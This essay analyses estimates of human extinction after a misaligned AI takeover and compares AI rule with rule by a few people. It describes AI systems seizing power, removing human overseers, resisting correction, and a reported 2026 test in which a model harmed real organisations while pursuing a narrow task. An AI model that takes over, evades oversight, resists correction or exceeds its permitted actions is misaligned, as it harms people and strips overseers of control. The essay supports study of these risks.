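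Levin compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because an impact kills around half the passengers only within a narrow range of speeds and angles. He thinks a superintelligence would similarly kill about half of humanity only within a narrow range of abilities and intentions. Many climates that suit electronics would kill people. Nuclear powers went from being able to destroy one city to tens of thousands within a few decades, and a superintelligence could likewise soon have far more destructive power than it needed to kill everyone.

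The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks because a plane's passengers all crash together, whereas humanity is spread across many places with different conditions. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, but many towns suffered little. A pandemic that a rogue AI released during a failed takeover could kill a similar share of people, and the survivors would still be in control. Levin's argument about defences explains why such a disaster could become much worse, but not why every region's defences would fail together.

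His argument about resistance also depends on how strong the AI is. If an uprising could threaten the AI, people who resist give it a reason to kill them. It still need not kill everyone, because once it has destroyed the armies and the factories that supply them, the survivors may be too weak to be worth killing. Levin considers this case improbable. If the AI is overwhelmingly strong, people can resist without endangering it, and guarding them takes very little effort.

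An AI wouldn't need Levin's combination of caring enough to avoid bloodshed but too little to prevent billions of later deaths either. It might take power with few deaths simply because that was the quickest way, as the Germans did in the Netherlands. It would then only have to care enough about people to build some shelters. It might build them for everyone, for only a million people, leaving billions to die, or for any number in between. But Levin may be right that an AI willing to shelter a million people would often shelter everyone, since even eight billion would need so little.

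Levin's other reason to expect extinction is that a rogue AI might not be rational. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually started hallucinating or adopted a malicious persona. He imagines a superintelligence whose physics experiment upsets its whole picture of reality, after which it sets out to kill everyone despite great sacrifice and risk to itself. Calculations about galaxies or its odds of victory would not restrain it. But an AI in that state might also fail, since killing everyone would require it to keep its machines running and pursue scattered survivors, possibly for years, so the scenario is most frightening if the AI loses only its sense of its own interests and stays competent.

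Even if outcomes cluster as Levin expects, his worse cluster includes futures without extinction, in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions. For almost everyone now living, this would be no different from extinction, but the species would still exist if such a zoo held 10,000 people.

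## Estimates of how likely extinction is after a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about half of the people now living would die on average. He calls the notes for Redwood Research behind these estimates "pretty low-effort", but they give a number for nearly every step, so readers who disagree can see which steps they dispute.

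### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, which could be slight regard or an outside incentive such as payment from aliens. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. The chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough is

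0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

or about 70%. Greenblatt then makes two small adjustments. He gives a 30% chance that the AI would care about human survival a good deal more than slightly, with a weight above one in a thousand, which would probably override impatience or the pressure of a race. This leads him to cut the 20% to 15%, and the product rises to about 72%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

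He doesn't show how he gets the 15%. It may come from the chance that the AI has no motive to keep people alive, which is also 15%, since he thinks everyone would die in that case.

To this he adds 4% for extinction by AIs that want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with strong preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the particular people now alive. He adds another 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself. The total is

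15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

which he rounds to 25%. Simple addition counts some futures twice. If the three dangers were independent, the chance that at least one of them caused extinction would be about 22%, but a difference of two points hardly matters when the inputs are this rough.

In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects an average of about 35% of people to die. Expected fatalities are therefore

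0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

So about half of the deaths Greenblatt expects occur in futures where humanity survives.

### Changing one number

The result depends mostly on the 85%. Let *r* be the chance that the AI has some motive to spare people. Suppose, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, that everyone dies if it has none, and that hostility or the takeover causes extinction in about 9% of the other cases. Then

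P(extinction | takeover) ≈ (1 − *r*) + 0.09*r*

With *r* at 85%, this gives 23%, close to Greenblatt's own answer. With *r* at 50%, it gives about 55%.

One of Greenblatt's readers agreed with the structure of his argument but could not put *r* above 10 to 15%. At the middle of that range, extinction is about 89% likely. The reader gave only a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training. The reader expected any concern for humans that survived a failure of alignment to be badly distorted, so that the AI would, for example, run crude simulations of people praising it around the clock.

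Whether an AI would have any reason to spare people affects the estimate far more than any other input. Raising the chance that the takeover itself causes extinction from 5% to 10% adds only about five percentage points. Greenblatt and his reader disagree about the first question, so their estimates can differ by more than 60 points even if they agree about nearly everything else.

### Levin's figures

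John Clark Levin, who expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone, gives three probabilities:

- 29% for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions
- 8% for a death toll between 1% and 99%
- 63% for a death toll below 1%.

He then puts expected fatalities at about 89% "conditional on takeover". That can't be right if all three probabilities already assume a takeover. Even if the middle group lost half its people on average, expected fatalities would be only about 33%.

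The 89% does follow if the 63% stands for worlds in which no takeover happens. Levin doesn't say this, so it is an inference from his arithmetic. Takeovers then make up the other 37%, of which extinction or near-extinction accounts for

29 / 37 ≈ 78%

and intermediate death tolls for the other 22%. If those kill half of humanity on average, expected fatalities come to 78% plus 11%, which is 89%.

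On this reading, Levin's two clusters mostly separate worlds without a takeover from worlds with one, and a takeover never kills fewer than 1% of people. His arguments don't support a claim that strong, since an AI able to take power quickly might kill hardly anyone in the process. His 78% also isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%, because the 78% includes futures in which a few humans survive.

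Levin remarks that his 89% is arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. If Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that 99% of people die, Levin's figure is 10 percentage points from theirs and about 39 from Greenblatt's. The geometric comparison uses the ratios between a person's chances of surviving. Levin's 11% is 11 times Yudkowsky and Soares's 1%, while Greenblatt's roughly 50% is about 4.5 times Levin's 11%.

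### Earlier estimates

In 2023 Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that 15 percentage points of this were for takeover by AIs that humans build, and 7 for a later takeover by smarter AIs that those AIs build. He gave an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover, which implies that half of takeovers would kill most people. He gave a further 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons soon after the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so none of these figures is for extinction. His more recent estimate of 15% over three years is for loss of control, and doesn't update these figures.

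Greenblatt's estimates have varied. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that a takeover had a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people, and that in two thirds of those cases it would kill everyone. That makes extinction about 33% likely. When another commenter asked why the 50% was so high, he answered that he was feeling more like a third that day, which would lower the chance of extinction to 22%. In a later edit, he put the chance of more than 99% of people dying at perhaps 20%, so extinction could be no more likely than that. These figures are all within about ten points of his 2025 estimate of 25%, which suggests that this estimate reflects a steady but imprecise impression.

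### Surveys and forecasting panels

Most published figures, like Hubinger's, do not assume a takeover, so they also depend on how likely one is. Someone who accepted Christiano's 22% for a takeover and Greenblatt's 25% for extinction after one would put extinction through takeover at 5.5%. A very high overall figure is more informative about what would follow a takeover. If a takeover is the only way AI could cause extinction, someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely must think it at least 95% likely after a takeover.

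Many surveys also ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked guests for the probability of either outcome before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another thought complete extinction would be fairly hard to cause. The guests already worked on these dangers, and one critic objected that the organisers had chosen them partly for sharing a particular outlook.

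Researchers in the wider field of AI gave lower estimates in 2023. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the question set no time limit. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5% on a similar question before the event began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap shows how much the answer depends on who is asked, although the audience had chosen to attend, the question was worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced since 2023.

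Language models agree with one another far more than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Their agreement adds little independent evidence.

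Forecasting panels ask about better-defined events, though not about takeovers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

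Without either assumption, the experts' median was 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). That publication introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models make similar forecasts. In September 2026, their combined estimate was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

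A death toll of 10% would leave more than seven billion people alive, so these forecasts are weak evidence about extinction. The same institute asked about both outcomes in an earlier tournament, in 2022. Its AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 3% for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave about 2.1% and 0.4%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that both groups expected such a catastrophe to stop short of extinction at least three times out of four. Some of those catastrophes would have involved people misusing AI, so the ratio isn't an estimate for takeovers.

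A few researchers have given much higher figures for extinction alone. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the probability at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

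| Estimate | Event | Assumes a takeover? | Extinction alone? | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025 | Average share of people killed | Yes | No | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Levin | Extinction or a tiny remnant | Yes, by inference | No | 78% |
| Levin | Average share of people killed | Yes | No | 89% |
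| Christiano, 2023 | More than half of humanity dies | Yes, by division | No | 50% |
| Irving, in Klainerman | Extinction, no date | No | Yes | About 50% |
| Williams, in Klainerman | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | No | Yes | 70% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | No | No | Median 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | No | No | Median 5% |
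| Language models, in Kauk | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | No | No | Median 10% |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | No | No | Median 5% |
| AI forecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | No | No | 12.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | No | Nearly | Median 3% |

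The estimates that assume a takeover all come from individuals who have written at length about AI risk. No large survey or panel covered here asked participants what would happen to people after a takeover.

People often quote estimates for other outcomes as if they were for extinction. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25% in a table of estimates that AI will cause human extinction. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei giving that range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a million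 deaths, about one person in 8,000, was enough to count as catastrophic.

### Whether such numbers mean anything

Shendruk calls the probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that would make their hunches about this more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that if many estimates are baseless, combining them produces a baseless result.

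Waiting won't provide the missing record either. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the journalist Tim Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made experts accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that this method is less satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. It works even less well for an estimate that assumes a takeover, because nothing that happens before the takeover can show whether Greenblatt or Levin was right, and afterwards only survivors could check.

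Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller disasters, because people can observe whether they happen and they may tell us something about larger ones. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. But a forecaster who predicted cyberattacks and accidents very well might still know nothing about whether a superintelligence would spare people after taking over, and Greenblatt's answer depends mainly on that.

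Even a careful calculation can mislead if its parts depend on one another, which is why Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, warns against simply multiplying guessed probabilities. The effect on Greenblatt's estimate is small. If the hostile AIs he worries about would all have caused extinction through expansion anyway, his 4% for hostility is redundant and his total falls to about 20%. Whether the chance of a motive to spare people is 85% or 12% matters far more.

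Davila Montenegro also thinks that analysis is possible without past cases if a forecast states its assumptions and explains what observations would change it. Greenblatt states his assumptions well in his notes but says less about what would change his mind. If he had written only that extinction was "unlikely" and his reader that it was "likely", they might have argued about pandemics, shelters or the speed of industrial growth, on which they hardly differ. Their numbers show that they disagree instead about what training does to an AI's preferences and whether anyone outside would offer the AI something in exchange for human survival.

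The same approach can help people who are much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two groups, one of which gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the other 0.12%. The organisers had them work together on the reasons for that gap and gave them an exact definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity had to go extinct or suffer a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy, so a prosperous humanity under an AI's rule would not have counted. Without that definition, the groups might have disagreed partly because they were forecasting different things.

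Shendruk is right that none of these figures is a measurement, and a newspaper that printed Greenblatt's 25% without his reasoning would mislead its readers. But parts of Greenblatt's argument rest on evidence. For example, physics limits how much an AI would lose by waiting a month. The 85% has almost no evidence behind it, and his reader puts the same number at 10 to 15%. Experiments on today's models are too weak to show which is closer to the truth. A reasonable person could put the chance of extinction after a takeover well below one half or well above it.

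Greenblatt thinks that raising the estimate from 10% to 90% shouldn't change most people's actions much, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano has said that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Carl Shulman argued that the difference matters because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said that telling them death is almost certain would therefore be deceptive if it isn't. He compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone. He said he had given the question only limited attention, but saw no plausible future for humanity after such a failure that didn't pass through something he would count as death.

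## How extinction, survival under AI rule and rule by a few people compare

Greenblatt and Shulman disagree about how much the exact chance of extinction matters mainly because they are counting different things. One can compare extinction, survival under a misaligned AI, and permanent rule by a few people with an obedient AI by asking:

- how many people now alive would die
- how the survivors would live
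- whether humanity could ever recover
- how valuable the long future would be, meaning everything that people or their successors might do with the reachable universe over billions of years.

| Measure | Extinction | Survival under AI rule | Rule by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | Everyone | About 35% on average, by Greenblatt's estimate | Perhaps very few, perhaps whole groups the ruler hates |
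| Lives of survivors | No survivors | From comfort to captivity | From comfort to persecution |
| Chance of recovery | None | Very small, unless the AI gives power back | Small, but rulers can die, blunder or relent |
| Value of the long future | Depends on what the AI wants | Almost the same as with extinction | Depends on what the ruler wants |

Extinction would kill the most people, but it is not clearly the worst outcome, because a hostile AI or a vengeful dictator could make survivors' lives worse than death.

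The chance of recovery is harder to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests rating people's influence over civilisation from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose that influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A country that let AI run its ministries would not be permanently disempowered if voters could still dismiss the AI. Under a superintelligence that nobody could resist, people would regain influence only if it let them. A human ruler with an obedient AI might be just as hard to remove, but would have more ways of losing power by accident.

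On the value of the long future, extinction and survival under AI rule are nearly tied. Let *h* be the share of the universe's resources that people keep, and let *H* and *A* be the value that people and the AI would create with each unit. The total value is

*hH* + (1 − *h*)*A*

Suppose people would use resources perfectly (*H* = 1), the AI would achieve a tenth as much with them (*A* = 0.1), and people would keep a billionth of all resources if they survived. The future is then worth 0.1000000009 if humanity survives and 0.1 if it doesn't. Almost all of the loss comes from the AI controlling the other resources.

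### Why they agree that it would be a disaster

Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree about whether people would survive, but survival barely affects that sum. They agree that a misaligned AI would probably make much worse use of the universe than people could. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not only about whether people die. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly expects the future to be much less good after a takeover, even if humanity survives.

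Soares thought the fate of the universe mattered much more than whether people ended up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or dead. One participant objected that Soares had switched from arguing that AI will kill everyone to arguing that survival would be pretty bad too. Soares repeated that his post covered only an indifferent AI.

Shulman thought most people care first about whether they and their families will be killed. He also pointed to a conflict of interest in Soares's prediction that everyone will die. Soares cares more than most of his audience about what happens to distant galaxies, and the prediction can frighten people who don't share that concern into supporting what he wants. Shulman thought Soares should therefore check the prediction as carefully as he would if it were inconvenient for him.

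Soares doubted that most people care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He guessed that the many who say they do would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. He accepted that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, though he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman replied that survivors need not be so restricted, since an AI could let them travel and use advanced technology while giving up little.

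Soares may be right about what people would value after long reflection. But a high chance of permanent disempowerment doesn't answer someone who asks whether their children will die. An accurate warning can still be alarming, since even Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of humanity on average.

### Whether losing power is bad in itself

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), distinguishes three things that an AI takeover could do to people:

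- *domination*, in which AIs have illegitimate power over people
- *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good everyday lives, with food, shelter, company and meaningful things to do
- *disenfranchisement*, in which humans have no influence over the course of civilisation.

People could live very well while having no say in almost everything that happens in the galaxy. In one of Bales's examples, they keep most of the Earth's resources and run their own affairs, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way.

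Bales mostly leaves open how bad any of this would be. He notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. His verdict on the Milky Way example would depend partly on whether the AIs' civilisation was morally good and whether morality requires us to put as many resources as possible to good use. If AIs had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might even be just for them to have most of the influence. But Bales adds that this wouldn't make creating them a good idea.

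By Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised under a human dictator, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. But the other eight billion people would have no more say than they would under an AI. If disenfranchisement is bad because people deserve a say in their future, then rule by one person is almost as bad as rule by an AI.

People who lost control to an AI but were comfortable and content might still be worse off, depending on what makes a life go well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an AI that removes its human overseers for humanity's own good while everyone else flourishes. If wellbeing is only pleasant experience, everyone else has lost nothing. But if it includes real options, or desires that nobody has manipulated, even very happy people may have lost something important.

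*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and argues that losing autonomy is itself an existential risk, because it would make people more like slaves, who live under someone else's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, so the comparison shows that comfort alone wouldn't make AI rule acceptable, but it doesn't show that AI rule would be as bad as extinction. Most people would rather live under a kind master than have everyone die, and they would also keep any small chance of becoming free.

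### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that an AI might make a better ruler than a person. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people learn from experience that selfishness can benefit them. Developers, by contrast, reward AIs for being kind and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its citizens. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

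But the AI that takes over may not be an average one. Davidson is much less certain about AIs' values than about people's, so the worst AIs could be far worse than the worst people. Suppose that 90 of 100 possible AIs score 9 out of 10 for their values and the other 10 score 0, while 80 of 100 people score 6 and the other 20 score 3. The AIs average 8.1 and the people 5.4. But if only those who score below 4 would seize power, AI rulers would score 0 and human rulers 3.

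Davidson thinks this overstates the problem, because whether an agent takes power depends less on its goals than on whether it respects the law, property and other people's freedom. An AI could have excellent goals and still take over to achieve them. If half of the AIs that seized power scored 9 and half scored 0, they would average 4.5, which is better than the human rulers' 3.

He also thinks the people who seize power would be more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. They might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A human ruler could also make terrible mistakes, such as mishandling threats from other powerful agents, though following an AI's advice would help. But a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people, and might behave better once secure.

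Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than takeover by a few people, but describes his note as rough. One of his doubts is that developers would increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward getting things done, which could give the AIs goals of little value to people. This doubt has become more serious since he wrote the note. In a 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 harmed real organisations while pursuing a narrow task, which fits his warning.

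Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong argued the opposite. One said an AI ruler is much more likely to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people. A human ruler who wants to be loved or feared needs living people. As long as people are alive, the world might become less terrible.

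Another reader replied that no human has ever had such complete power. Hitler protected his inner circle while pursuing genocide, but he needed their cooperation. With advanced AI, a dictator could replace people with artificial companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive, and might then kill more than 95% of humanity. The first reader suspected that the need for human company is too strong for that. This is plausible for most people, but a dictator could satisfy that need with a few thousand courtiers.

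A regime run by AI could also outlast its human founder, and advanced medicine might postpone the founder's death indefinitely. There is more reason to hope that the ruler would relent than that death would end the regime. People do sometimes change their minds, and a ruler with unlimited wealth could make billions of people rich without noticing the expense. Even a selfish ruler with a little concern for others might do so, just as an AI with slight regard for people might spare them.

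So rule by a few people is probably better than AI rule in terms of deaths or the chance of recovery. Davidson's case is stronger on how the survivors would live, because deliberate cruelty seems more likely from a person than from an indifferent AI. It is hard to say which would be better for the long-term future. A selfish person might still fill the universe with things that humans value, such as friendship and art, while an AI with alien goals might create nothing of value.

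### How alignment could arm a dictator

Making AI obedient reduces the danger of an AI takeover but makes a human one easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines how far developers can avoid this trade-off. If an AI pursues one group's goals, that group can use it against everyone else. Aligning the AI with everyone whose interests count would leave nobody outside the group, so alignment doesn't have to make a human takeover easier.

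In practice, though, the techniques work for almost any goal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kinds they prefer. Raters could favour answers that are honest or answers that show loyalty to the chief executive. In *representation engineering*, engineers find the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as honesty and strengthen it. They can use the same method to make a model dishonest. In *constitutional AI*, an AI gives the feedback instead of people. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that this method could also make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

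AI safety researchers often want an AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct its goals or shut it down. Its developers can then fix their mistakes. But a dictator who gained control of a corrigible AI could change its goals just as easily. An AI that firmly resisted such changes would be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if its goals were bad.

Operators can use an AI for a long and complicated plot if it keeps adopting their latest goals. If it keeps the goals they had when they trained it, they may lose control of it when their plans change. That makes a plot harder, but the AI may also work against people who change their minds for good reasons.

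Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about *robustness*, which means making an AI behave well even in unfamiliar situations and when users try to trick it. Robustness research does not directly give anyone a new way to choose the AI's goals. However, a very robust AI could be hard to correct if its developers chose its goals badly.

Torges puts the chance of control by a few people at 23% if developers solve alignment, which gives a rough idea of the size of the trade-off. If an AI takeover follows half of alignment failures, and research raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 60%, the chance of an AI takeover falls from 25% to 20%, while the chance of rule by a few people rises from 11.5% to 13.8%. The research then does more harm than good only if rule by a few people is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an AI takeover.

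That is a high bar. If an AI takeover kills half of humanity on average, even a dictator who killed everyone would be only twice as bad by that measure. If an AI takeover loses half the value of the long future, a dictator would have to give the future negative value to be more than twice as bad, for example by filling the universe with suffering. So people can agree with Davidson about which ruler would be worse and still support alignment research.

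The result changes if misaligned AIs rarely take over. If only one alignment failure in ten led to a takeover, the same research would lower the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point but raise the chance of rule by a few people by 2.3 points. Alignment research would then need to come with much stronger protection against coups.

### A pause

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates four strategies by how much danger would remain under each. The ratings are the judgements of its authors, who consider every strategy except a halt reckless. In one strategy, "threat of sabotage", countries would deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

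| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, with an off switch | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A pause in AI development could reduce the dangers from both misaligned AI and power-hungry people. Researchers would have more time to work on alignment, and legislators would have more time to decide whom the AI must obey. But the pause would have to cover all the leading developers, since a country that stopped alone could fall behind its rivals. Enforcing a worldwide pause would also require powerful inspectors, and somebody would have to prevent them from abusing their position. If governments used the time only to make AI more obedient, the danger of dictatorship could be greater after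 the pause than before it.

How long a pause is worthwhile depends on whether one counts lives saved now or the value of the long-term future. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. A generous assumption is that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. In that case, if an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average, a year's pause saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points. For the long-term future, a year's delay loses only about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe. If a takeover would lose half the future's value, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than about one in three billion.

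Someone who cares mainly about the long future should therefore accept a very long pause even if it makes AI only very slightly safer, while a person more concerned with people alive today should want more evidence that each extra year is making AI safer.

### A single state-led project

A government that merged its country's leading AI companies into one project could end the race between them, impose the same safeguards on everyone and guard the strongest models closely, so that fewer terrorists and criminals would get hold of them. But the merger, like any nationalisation of AI companies, would make it easier for the head of government to seize power.

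Its effect on the danger from misaligned AI depends on how other countries respond. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race for it, so an American attempt to win a race could help start one. Rushed work on both sides could then cancel out the safety gained by ending competition within the US.

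In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring* raises similar worries, but concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

Several countries could run the project together instead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what should happen if the first AGI project might become, in effect, a world government, and favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares under an explicitly temporary agreement. Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Sharing control would prevent any one president from giving the AI orders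 alone, but only if the other members could stop the country that housed the computers from taking them over. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* still lists concentration of power among the main reasons to hesitate over such a project, along with bureaucracy and bad decisions.

### Wide distribution

If many people had strong AI, anyone planning a coup would face armies, companies and citizens with AI of their own, so no single ruler could easily overpower the rest. Independent researchers could also study the models and find dangers that the developers had missed or hidden.

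But more developers would mean more chances to lose control of a dangerous AI. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of one, the chance that at least one did would be about 18%. The chance could be lower in practice, because developers who use the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Other people's AIs might also contain an escaped AI, if they were strong enough and did not join it.

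A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can't do so if it publishes the model's weights, which let anyone run the model privately and train away its safeguards. But selling access spreads power less widely, since the company can also cut off its political opponents. Requiring companies to serve customers on equal terms, while letting them refuse plainly dangerous requests, would reduce that problem but not remove it.

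Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect some measures to reduce both dangers, including less racing to build AI, outside risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm. People can adopt these measures without deciding whether a dictator would be worse than a misaligned AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, and those audits could also find goals that nobody intended.
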